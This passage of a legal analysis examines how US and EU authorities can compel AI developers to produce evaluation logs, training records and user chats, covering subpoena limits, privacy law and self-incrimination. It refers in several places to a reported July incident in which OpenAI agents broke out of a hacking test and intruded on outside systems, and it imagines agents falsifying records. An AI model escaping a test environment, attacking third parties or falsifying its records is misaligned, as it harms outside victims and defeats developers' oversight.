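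The developers' public responses have been mild. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI had promised to "engage constructively" with the FTC, and found no statement from Anthropic. On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that Anthropic had warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

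None of these reports mentions a petition to quash or a court case over the FTC's demands. If the FTC served both CIDs on the day it sent them, the companies had until 3 November at the latest to file petitions, unless staff gave them longer. Negotiations with FTC staff are private, so the companies may not have handed everything over, even though no objection has been reported.

The companies have also made promises that could support later demands for records. On 29 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Anthropic and Google signed a safety accord at the White House. The accord is not binding, but Duball reported that it commits developers to more internal oversight and independent audits. The FTC has long treated a company's failure to keep its public promises as deceptive, especially in privacy cases. If a developer told customers that it followed the accord, the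 FTC could ask for the audits to check that claim.

### What state AI laws add

Four state laws on AI go beyond general consumer protection. The California, New York and Illinois laws mainly require the largest developers to create certain documents and publish or file some of them. The Texas law instead lists what the state's attorney general may request after a complaint.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the most expensive models reach. The main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

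The law requires these companies to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but must keep the removed information for five years.

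SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the July intrusion fits no category, since nobody was hurt and the agents were taking a hacking test. California could reply that the test was not designed to make them deceive OpenAI. Even if OpenAI had to report the intrusion, the report would be only a summary. SB 53 gives Attorney General Bonta no separate power to demand the underlying logs, so he still needs a subpoena under the Government Code.

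New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Large developers must register with the state, publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have given investigators much more. It required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests, and to keep those records until five years after they stopped offering the model. The attorney general could also have requested the full safety protocol, with only the redactions that federal law requires. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to SB 53, and these appear to have dropped the duty to keep such detailed test records. That duty would have been valuable in a case like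 OpenAI's, where the published report left out the prompt its researchers gave the agents.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and resembles the other two laws. It mainly adds an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. An audit would produce records that the developer does not write. The Illinois attorney general already has subpoena powers under the state's consumer fraud law, and could use them to ask an auditor for its working papers if they were relevant to a suspected deception.

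The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, covers far more companies, since it has no threshold for computing power or revenue. It does not make developers file regular reports. If someone complains through a state website that a company has broken the act, the attorney general can send the company a CID asking for:

- a general description of the system's purpose, intended use and benefits;
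- the type of data used to train it;
- the categories of data it takes in;
- the outputs it produces;
- any metrics the company uses to evaluate its performance;
- its known limitations;
- the company's monitoring and safeguards after release;
- any other relevant documents reasonably necessary for the investigation.

A company could answer most of these items with a written description, without handing over its raw records. "Any metrics" could include the scores from internal evaluations, and the last item could extend to the tests themselves. But the complaint must allege a violation of the act, which bans a short list of practices, such as designing a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. An agent's escape from a hacking test against its developer's wishes would not obviously fall under any of them. Texas would probably do better to investigate such a case under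 its ordinary consumer protection law.

### The 2023 federal reporting rule

The federal government briefly required developers to report test results even if there had been no complaint or incident. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, directing the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold California later used, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data.

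Developers had to tell the department about training they were carrying out or planning, who held the model weights, and how they protected those weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-teaming. Until the government issued testing guidance, this included the results of any tests of whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, make biological weapons easier to develop, influence events through software, or copy itself. ExploitGym would have fallen within the first category. But the order did not require companies to run these tests, so a developer that did less red-teaming would have had less to report.

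Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The act allows the government to require reports, inspect records and take testimony when it needs them to administer the act. Critics argued that Congress meant this power for managing supplies, not for supervising software. In January 2024 the White House said it had used the act to compel developers to report safety test results. That September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule.

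President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. No court had decided whether the Defense Production Act allowed such a demand, so a future president could try again if Congress keeps the act's information powers in force.

### Federal bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would write a stronger version of these demands into law. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department could ask a developer for source code, training data, model weights and details of how it trained the model. The department could then test the model, including by red-teaming.

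The penalty would be at least $1 million per day of violation, and a developer could not release a model without complying. A company that resisted would therefore have to keep its product off the market, whereas a company resisting a CID can go on selling. The bill would also make the government less dependent on developers' own evaluations, because a company that had run few of them would still have to undergo the department's tests.

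A separate bill, the TRAIN Act, deals only with training records. It would let copyright owners obtain a subpoena from a federal court clerk if they believed in good faith that a developer had trained a model on their work. If the developer refused to comply, a court could presume that the developer had copied the work, unless the developer proved otherwise.

Neither bill has become law. Both will lapse if they are not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, although their sponsors could reintroduce them.

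## How broad a demand may be, and whose privacy limits it

An authority may have the power to demand records and still ask for too much. A developer can object that the demand covers irrelevant material or would take too long to answer, that officials are using it to punish rather than investigate, or that the records contain users' private conversations. Judges rarely cancel a whole demand on these grounds, but the objections mostly help developers negotiate a narrower one.

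### Relevance and burden in US courts

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches. Police normally need a warrant based on probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. An agency demanding documents from a company needs much less. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), a newspaper publisher refused to show its records to a federal official who was checking whether it had obeyed wage law. The Supreme Court sided with the official, ruling that he did not need probable cause as long as the law authorised his inquiry, the documents were relevant to it, and his description of them was not too vague or too broad.

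Courts usually quote the test from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a dispute over an FTC order that made salt producers report how they were complying with an earlier ruling against them. A demand is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. Under the opinion, an agency may investigate out of "nothing more than official curiosity". The U.S. Supreme Court also expected a company to ask the agency for reasonable terms before going to court, which the salt producers had not done. A developer therefore weakens its case if it ignores the FTC's staff and then argues in court that the demand is excessive.

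Relevance depends on what the authority is investigating. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the investigation as one into a "massive" data breach. Records of the July test are plainly relevant to that. Request 16 is harder to justify because it covers every evaluation of advanced hacking ability and has no start date. Alabama could argue that earlier tests would show whether OpenAI knew its agents might escape. That argument would justify requesting tests of agents in the same research network, but not an old multiple-choice exam on computer security.

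When a company objects that a demand is too burdensome, US courts generally ask whether answering it would seriously disrupt the company's normal business. Expense alone rarely meets that standard. A company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing will struggle to convince a judge that a document search would cause that much disruption.

A company must also have a chance to object before the government punishes it for refusing to hand over records. Los Angeles once required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and an owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the rule because owners could not first take the dispute to a neutral decision-maker. The Court left an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing, but AI development does not yet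 appear to be one of them.

Alabama's subpoena and the FTC's civil investigative demands satisfy *Patel*, because a judge must order compliance before the company can be punished for refusing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act might not satisfy it. The Act's penalty of at least $1 million a day would be hard to defend if it started accruing while a developer was still contesting the demand in court.

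### Reasons and necessity in EU courts

EU courts look closely at the reasons the Commission gives for demanding information. The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016). A German cement maker challenged a 94-page questionnaire in which the Commission asked for details of many transactions across twelve member states over ten years. The Commission gave the company twelve weeks to answer most of the questions and refused its request for another eighteen weeks.

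HeidelbergCement won because the Commission had barely explained its demand for information. The Commission's decision described an investigation into restrictions on imports, market-sharing, price coordination and "other anti-competitive practices" in cement and related products. The Court called this vague and generic. The Commission had to state clearly what it suspected, so that the company and a judge could tell whether the information was necessary. It did not have to reveal its evidence or set out a full legal analysis.

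Clifford Chance's *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's Cement judgments* (2016) interprets the judgment to mean that the more burdensome a request is, the more fully it must be explained. The Court did not rule that 94 pages were too many. It also took into account that the Commission had first inspected cement companies more than two years earlier, and so could reasonably have been expected to know what it was looking for.

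Article 91 of the AI Act also requires the Commission to state the purpose of its request, and a provider will probably rely on the cement judgment if that purpose is vague. The comparison is not exact, because in competition cases the Commission investigates suspected infringements, whereas Article 91 lets it ask for what it needs to assess compliance. The Commission might therefore have to name only the duty it is checking, such as the duty to assess systemic risks, without alleging that the provider has breached it.

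A later case, brought by Meta, shows how much the Commission can demand once it has stated its suspicions properly. The Commission was investigating Facebook's use of data and Marketplace, its classified-ads service, and asked Meta for internal documents containing certain search terms. Months of negotiation reduced the number of employees whose files Meta had to search from 58 to three, according to Alessi's *T-451/20* (2026). Meta still produced almost a million documents by August 2020. The search terms included phrases as common as "big question", "for free" and "shut down", according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (2023). Failure to comply could have cost the company €8 million a day.

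Meta argued that such terms were bound to catch large numbers of irrelevant documents. The General Court, which hears these cases first, rejected the argument in May 2023. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023), the Commission passed the usual test because it could reasonably suppose that the information would help. The judges refused to assess the demand as a whole, reviewing only the search terms that Meta had specifically challenged in its application and presuming that the others were lawful. An AI provider that objects to a long list of requests should therefore challenge them one by one, because a general complaint will probably fail.

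Meta appealed, disputing the refusal to assess the demand as a whole, according to *Case C-496/23 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). The two sides also disagreed about the number of search terms. At the hearing, the Commission's lawyer said there were hundreds rather than thousands, according to *Meta slams EU's aberrant antitrust demands for data on Facebook* (Cyprus Mail, 2025).

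In February 2026 Athanasios Rantos, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice, recommended that it dismiss Meta's appeal. He thought that an assessment of necessity "cannot be based on purely quantitative criteria", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026). His opinion does not bind the judges, who do not appear to have ruled yet.

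### What "all documents" could mean

A rough calculation shows how much reading a demand for all documents about one class of evaluations might require. Suppose a developer has run 30 evaluations of hacking ability, each with 200 tasks, and ran every task ten times on each of five model versions. That makes 30 × 200 × 5 × 10 = 300,000 transcripts. Suppose also that 40 employees worked on the tests and that each has 15,000 emails and chat messages from the period. The table is based on a reading time of ten minutes per transcript and one minute per message.

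| Demand | Items | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Every transcript | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| A random sample of transcripts | 1,000 | 167 |
| Every message of 40 employees | 600,000 | 10,000 |
| Every message of three employees | 45,000 | 750 |

The developer could hand over most of the 300,000 transcripts unread and leave the authority to read them. Reading them all would take 25 people a year. Lawyers review documents mainly to remove privileged or private material, and the log of an automated hacking test usually contains little of either. Staff messages do need review, because any of them might contain legal advice. A developer that wants to reduce its own costs should therefore negotiate first over which employees the demand covers, as Meta did.

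AI further weakens the objection that a demand is too burdensome, because a company that sells agents for reading documents would struggle to convince a judge that its own logs can't be searched. The company could reply that AI reviewers make mistakes, as METR's researchers found when they used agents to read the July transcripts. But that is a reason to check a sample by hand rather than to withhold all the records.

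Sampling works well for common behaviour. If agents had falsified their records in 7% of a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, the true rate in all 300,000 would very probably lie between 5% and 9%. A sample like this would be enough for an authority that only wanted to know whether a safety claim was broadly accurate.

A sample can easily miss rare events, however. If agents had broken out of the test environment in 30 of the 300,000 transcripts, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them. An authority investigating escapes therefore needs a search of the full set. Searching for words like "password" and "exploit" would not help much, since they probably appear in nearly every transcript of a hacking test. The authority would do better to ask for every run in which an agent connected to an address outside the test network. The developer can find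 those runs automatically, and the authority can then ask for the complete transcripts and the staff messages about them.

A sensible compromise on a demand like request 16 would be a list of all evaluations with dates and scores, every run with an outside connection, and a random sample of the rest. Alabama would lose little by accepting it, because it could ask for more if it found something worrying in the sample.

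### Demands made for an improper purpose

A demand for relevant records can still be unlawful if officials made it for an improper purpose. The main US precedent is *United States v. Powell* (1964), in which the Internal Revenue Service wanted to re-examine old tax records. The Supreme Court said the agency had to show that it had a legitimate purpose, that the records might be relevant to that purpose, that it did not already have the information, and that it had followed its own procedures. Courts have since applied similar requirements to other agencies.

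Under *Powell*, a court must not enforce a demand meant to harass someone or to pressure them into settling an unrelated dispute. The recipient has to prove the abuse, usually with little evidence of what officials were thinking. In *United States v. Clarke* (2014), the Supreme Court held that recipients may question officials about their motives only after pointing to specific facts that plausibly suggest bad faith.

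The First Amendment protects freedom of speech and association, so a recipient can also argue that the government issued the demand in retaliation for something the recipient said. The recipient must show that the speech was protected, that the demand would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was the reason for the demand.

Media Matters, a left-leaning non-profit that monitors the media, made this argument against the FTC. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri had demanded its records after it published an article criticising Elon Musk and his social network X, and federal courts in Washington, D.C., blocked both investigations as probable retaliation, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. In May 2025 the FTC also sent a demand, saying it was investigating whether advertisers had colluded to boycott certain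 platforms.

The demand was very broad: it covered Media Matters' financial statements, all its studies of advertising on social media, and "all data sets and code" needed to repeat those studies, according to an October 2025 order by the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2025). For an AI evaluator, a demand for the equivalent data and code would amount to a demand for all its research.

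Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand in August 2025. Media Matters quotes her finding that the agency had probably acted with "retaliatory animus". The D.C. Circuit declined in October to suspend her order while the FTC appealed. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, considers it "almost unheard of" for a federal court to stop an agency before the agency has asked a judge to enforce its demand.

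In April 2026 the FTC withdrew the demand and similar ones to two other groups (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others*, 2026). It had already settled its claims against major advertisers. Sooknanan's order was preliminary, so it established only that Media Matters was likely to win.

The Supreme Court strengthened this kind of challenge days later, on 29 April. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious anti-abortion group, as part of a consumer protection investigation. The state wanted donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and employers. According to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court* (2026), it planned to ask a sample of donors whether they had wrongly believed that the centres provided abortions. The case, originally *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Platkin*, was renamed *v. Davenport*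 when the state's attorney general changed.

The Supreme Court unanimously held that the subpoena injured First Choice as soon as the state issued it, because it would deter people from associating with the group. That injury was enough to let the group sue (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). It could go straight to federal court without waiting for a state court to compel it to comply (Ropes & Gray, *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge*, 2026).

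Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* goes further and reports that the state "likely crossed the line into a First Amendment violation". But the holding settles only when and where First Choice may sue, and a lower court still has to decide whether the subpoena was lawful. *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (Dreid, 2026) reports that by 1 May Media Matters was already arguing that the ruling supported its own case.

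OpenAI and Anthropic would find it hard to use either precedent. In the Media Matters case, officials had made numerous public statements about punishing political opponents, and the developers would need comparable evidence. Andrew Ferguson, who opened the investigation of the two developers, also chaired the FTC when it pursued Media Matters, but that alone does not prove a political motive. The FTC can also point to agents that broke into other organisations' systems as an obvious reason to investigate.

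METR would have a better argument against an FTC demand for its records, because its report on the July intrusion is clearly protected speech. METR would still have to show that the FTC was reacting to the report rather than looking for evidence about OpenAI. A demand for the names of METR's donors would be much more like the New Jersey subpoena.

Alabama's request 8, for the names of OpenAI employees who have raised concerns about model testing, also resembles a demand for a donor list in that it could make people reluctant to speak up. But employees who complain to their employer are not obviously exercising a right of association, and it would be awkward for OpenAI to assert that right on behalf of its own critics. A First Amendment argument against compelled public speech would not help OpenAI either, because Alabama is asking for information rather than making the company publish a statement.

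EU law has its own rule against improper motives, called misuse of powers. To prove this, a company must show that an authority used a power for a purpose other than the one the law gave it for. According to Alessi, Meta included this claim in its challenge and lost on it too.

### User conversations and the Stored Communications Act

Model logs from commercial products raise a different problem because they contain what users wrote. Users ask chatbots about illnesses, marriages and legal trouble, and they have no say in negotiations between a developer and an agency.

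The main US statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It forbids companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from voluntarily giving the government the contents of customers' communications, except in cases such as an emergency or user consent. The government generally needs a search warrant to compel a provider to hand over contents. The statute allows a subpoena for some older or remotely stored material if the customer receives notice, but in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored emails, and large providers have insisted on one ever since. The government can obtain basic account details, such as a customer's name, payment method and times of use, with a subpoena.

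This would seriously hinder the FTC, which investigates civil violations and cannot obtain search warrants. Where the act applies, the agency would need users' consent to get their conversations from the provider. State prosecutors can seek warrants, but only in criminal investigations.

It is unclear whether the act covers chatbots, which did not exist in their current form when Congress passed it. One part protects services that let people send and receive electronic communications. Courts have generally held that a business does not become such a service just because customers send it messages through its website. ChatGPT users write to OpenAI's own system, so OpenAI looks more like an online shop than an email provider.

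The act also protects remote computing services, which store or process data for the public, a description that fits chatbots fairly well. But this protection applies only if the provider may not look at the contents for any other purpose. A developer that reserves the right to train its models on users' chats probably fails that condition. If so, the act would give more protection to a business customer whose contract forbids training than to an ordinary user who never changed the default settings. No appeals court appears to have settled the question. OpenAI's policy is to require a warrant before giving US law enforcement the contents of chats, which avoids the issue in most cases but does not bind a court.

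### What EU data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to chat logs whenever they contain information about identifiable people. A company needs a legal basis to hand such information over, and an obligation under EU law counts as one. A valid request under Article 91 of the AI Act can therefore provide that basis. The company must still send only what is necessary, and the Commission must follow a parallel regulation when it handles the data.

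Stricter rules protect data about health, religion, sexual orientation and similar matters. In the Meta case, the General Court set out three conditions for using such data. The use must serve a significant public interest based in EU law, it must be necessary for that interest, and that law must be proportionate and include safeguards for the people concerned.

The safeguard in that case was a virtual data room for sensitive personal documents that had nothing to do with Meta's business. A few members of the Commission's team examined them in the presence of Meta's lawyers and chose which to place on the file. Meta could first remove names and other identifying details, although the Commission could ask for the full version if the investigation required it. The safeguard did not cover documents that mixed business matters with personal information, and Advocate General Rantos saw nothing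 wrong with that.

A provider could fairly argue that chat logs deserve at least as much protection as the private emails of Meta's executives. But officials could not review millions of conversations in a data room where lawyers watch them read one document at a time. The Commission would have to take a small sample, remove identifying details, or both.

US demands for European users' logs conflict directly with EU law. An Alabama subpoena does not give the company the legal basis for disclosure that an obligation under EU law would. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, though the company may have another lawful ground for the transfer. US courts have often ordered companies to produce documents despite foreign laws like this one. The practical solution is to leave European users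 out of the demand, and an agency enforcing American consumer law would seldom lose much by doing so.

### The order for 20 million ChatGPT logs

The most important ruling on chat logs so far comes from private litigation. The *New York Times*, the *Chicago Tribune* and many authors are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a case combining 16 lawsuits, according to The National Law Review (2026). They wanted conversations with ChatGPT to see how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of these logs, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so a demand for all of them would be unrealistic.

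The parties instead fought over a sample of 20 million conversations, no more than about 0.2% of the total. OpenAI drew it at random from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024. The sample excluded business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the offer and on 7 November 2025 ordered the company to produce the whole sample. In December she refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that she found OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk. OpenAI was removing identifying details from the logs, and a protective order restricted what the plaintiffs could do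 with them.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. According to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), he wrote that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. The Stored Communications Act does not allow such balancing, so Stein presumably did not treat the Act as barring disclosure. His ruling does not decide whether a government agency could get the same logs with a subpoena.

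Still, an agency could copy the method. If the FTC suspected that a chatbot gave dangerous advice more often than its developer claimed, it would need harmless conversations as well as harmful ones to calculate the rate. That is a good reason not to let the developer pick out the relevant logs. A random sample without names would let the FTC estimate the rate while exposing only a tiny fraction of users.

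Even after de-identification software deletes names and phone numbers, a user who has described a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job may still be recognisable. Removing the link between a user's conversations would reduce this risk, but an attorney general investigating how a chatbot affected a teenager over several months needs to follow that teenager from one conversation to the next.

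Even after the sample, Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A developer that agrees to a sample may therefore only postpone a larger demand.

### Logs of internal tests

Most of these privacy objections do not apply to logs of internal tests. In an evaluation like ExploitGym, the developer sets the tasks and its own model carries them out. There is no customer for the Stored Communications Act to protect, and the GDPR may apply only to the names of staff. A developer that cites user privacy to withhold such logs should have to show that they contain users' data.

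Some safety tests contain real users' conversations. For example, developers can replay old chats to see whether a new model would answer more safely. The July transcripts may also contain the login credentials and private code that the agents took from outsiders. OpenAI can reasonably ask to black these out, although Alabama's subpoena allows redactions only for privileged material.

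## Whether companies and their staff can refuse to incriminate themselves

A developer that cannot withhold a test log on privacy grounds may still want to do so because the log shows that the company broke the law. The privilege against self-incrimination is the right not to be forced to supply evidence of one's own offence. Companies do not have this right in the United States, and in the European Union they can use it only to avoid admitting that they broke the rules. Their executives and engineers have stronger rights, but these protect their statements better than their documents.

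### Florida's criminal investigation

Most of the authorities that demanded records from AI developers in 2026 were conducting civil investigations, but on 21 April Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. It concerned a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier that killed two people and wounded six. Prosecutors had read the conversations between ChatGPT and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said in the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). Under Florida law, anyone who aids or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it.

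Since ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors would have to charge the company or someone who works there. Uthmeier was considering charges against the company, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). OpenAI denied responsibility. Its spokeswoman told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged violence, and that the company was cooperating with investigators (Schneider, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*, 2026).

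The subpoena covers policies and "internal training materials" from March 2024 to April 2026 that concern users who threaten to harm themselves or others, or OpenAI's cooperation with law enforcement. It also covers charts of OpenAI's senior managers and lists of everyone working on ChatGPT on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting.

Florida seems to have meant guidance for staff when it requested training materials, although Law360 took the request to cover how OpenAI trains its language model. The request pairs the materials with policies, and one of the items concerns reporting crimes to the police, which is mainly a job for employees. If Florida meant staff guidance, the subpoena does not cover datasets, run logs or internal evaluations. But developers also give written instructions to the people they pay to grade a model's answers during training. Instructions for grading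 answers to a user who threatens violence would be both staff guidance and a training record.

Uthmeier continued a civil investigation alongside the criminal one, according to GigaLaw's *Florida Attorney General Issues Subpoenas to OpenAI Over Threats*. The ABA Journal reported that in June he sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they had ignored safety warnings and marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing its risks. By September he was also asking for new laws to penalise chatbot companies, which suggests he may doubt that existing law is enough (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). Later that month he asked the court in the civil case to block OpenAI's development work (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). He does not appear to have charged anyone at OpenAI.

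### Why the privilege exists

The best-known argument for the privilege against self-incrimination is that it spares people a cruel choice. Without it, a guilty witness would have to confess, lie and risk a perjury charge, or stay silent and go to jail for contempt. A company has no conscience and cannot be jailed, so it does not face this choice. The people who answer on its behalf may well face it, which is a reason to protect them rather than the company.

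A second argument is that the state should prove its case without making the suspect do the work. This argument fits companies better than the first, since a conviction can ruin a company too, and prosecutors who can order a suspect to assemble the evidence have less reason to investigate carefully. But evidence of a company's offence is often only in its own files. For example, Hugging Face could see what OpenAI's agents did on its servers, but not what OpenAI's staff knew about the agents.

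The third argument is that compelled statements can be unreliable, because people under pressure sometimes confess to things they did not do. Companies may do something similar when they accept blame to avoid the expense of a longer investigation. But a subpoena cannot change what a log has already recorded, so the concern applies to statements a company makes under compulsion and hardly at all to records it already has.

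At most, these arguments support a narrow privilege for companies, covering new admissions but not existing documents. The EU has adopted roughly that position, while the United States gives companies no privilege against self-incrimination.

### The collective-entity rule in the United States

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from forcing a person to be "a witness against himself" in a criminal case. Courts do not apply this protection to companies, unions or partnerships, an exception called the collective-entity rule.

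The rule that U.S. companies cannot refuse to incriminate themselves began with *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). Hale, who worked for a tobacco company, refused to give its documents to a grand jury, a group of citizens who investigate and decide whether to bring charges. The U.S. Supreme Court called a corporation "a creature of the State", so the government could check how it used the powers the law had given it. In *Wilson v. United States* (1911), the Court added that a company's president had to produce its books even if they incriminated him, though he could still refuse to give incriminating testimony.

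That reasoning did not cover labour unions, because states do not create them. When a union officer refused to produce the union's records in *United States v. White* (1944), the Court adopted a new test, which asked whether an organisation was impersonal enough to represent the common interests of a group rather than the private interests of its members. In *Bellis v. United States* (1974), it held that even a law firm with three partners met this test. An AI start-up with three founders would therefore have no stronger claim to the privilege against self-incrimination than OpenAI.

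In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Court changed the law for individuals by holding that the privilege does not protect the contents of documents they wrote voluntarily, because nobody compelled the writing. But handing over a document can itself reveal that it exists, that the person has it and that it is genuine. Under the act-of-production doctrine, a person can therefore refuse to hand over a document if doing so would amount to incriminating testimony.

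Randy Braswell tried to use this doctrine in 1986. He controlled two companies, and his wife and mother were also directors but had no say in the business. A grand jury subpoena addressed to him by name demanded the companies' records, and he argued that producing them would incriminate him personally.

In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected, by five votes to four, Randy Braswell's argument that he could refuse to hand over company records because doing so would incriminate him. The majority reasoned that a company can act only through people, so Braswell would be producing the records as its agent. It said that letting him refuse would in effect give the company a privilege it did not have and make white-collar crime much harder to prosecute. But prosecutors could not tell a jury that Braswell had handed over the records himself.

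Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, thought the majority was relying on a fiction. The government had named Braswell in the subpoena because it wanted the right to make him, rather than some other employee, comply. Kennedy argued that prosecutors could get the records anyway by granting him immunity limited to the act of producing them. But he accepted that companies themselves have no privilege, and no justice disagreed, so the dissent would not help OpenAI withhold its own records.

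Critics have challenged the rule on several grounds. Maclin (2021), in *Long Overdue*, argued that the Fifth Amendment protects every "person" and makes no exception for employees. He was mainly defending company officers, but he also pointed out that the Court has often stated, without ever directly holding, that companies lack the privilege. In *Hale*, for example, the witness had already received immunity when he made his claim. Maclin's argument about the early cases has some merit, but the majority in *Braswell* treated the question as settled, and a trial judge is unlikely to reopen it.

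In 1986 Samuel Alito, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that the Court had "experienced great difficulty in articulating a durable rationale" for the rule that companies have no privilege against self-incrimination (quoted in Burton, Murphy and Meredith, 2017, *The arrival of Justice Gorsuch may bring opportunity to reform the collective*). The Court has since given companies stronger rights to political speech, which makes the rule look odder. According to Maclin, Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch have also shown interest in rethinking the Fifth Amendment in line with its original meaning. Their doubts mostly concern whether it should protect individuals from handing over documents, so a company would still have to persuade them that it counts as a "person" under the amendment.

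The practical argument for the rule seems stronger than the historical one, especially for AI. A developer usually keeps its training records and test logs on servers it owns or rents, and few outsiders see them. If the company could withhold them whenever they showed an offence, prosecutors would often have no other way to find out what happened.

Recent challenges to *Braswell* have failed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard one from the sole owner of several businesses. They included two law firms that had failed to pay employment taxes withheld from their staff, according to the Department of Justice (2019), which urged the Supreme Court not to review the case. *Braswell* had left open whether a company's only officer and employee might refuse to produce its records, since a jury would guess who had produced them. In its 2018 ruling,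 *In re Twelve Grand Jury Subpoenas*, the Ninth Circuit held that *Braswell* was still good law and that a company's size made no difference.

In 2024 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and other opponents of the Corporate Transparency Act argued that the act violated the privilege against self-incrimination by requiring many companies to tell the Treasury who owned them (Law360's *National Small Business United, et al v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*). The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, upheld the act in December 2025. According to Holland & Knight (2025), the court rejected two challenges, one based on the limits of Congress's power over commerce and the other on the ban on unreasonable searches, so the ruling does little to settle the argument about self-incrimination.

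Oddly, the rule can make a very small developer's protection depend on whether she has formed a company. A hobbyist who releases a modified model under her own name may be able to resist a subpoena for its training records if producing them would incriminate her. If she had first formed a one-person company to release it, a court in California would order her to hand them over.

### The narrower right in the European Union

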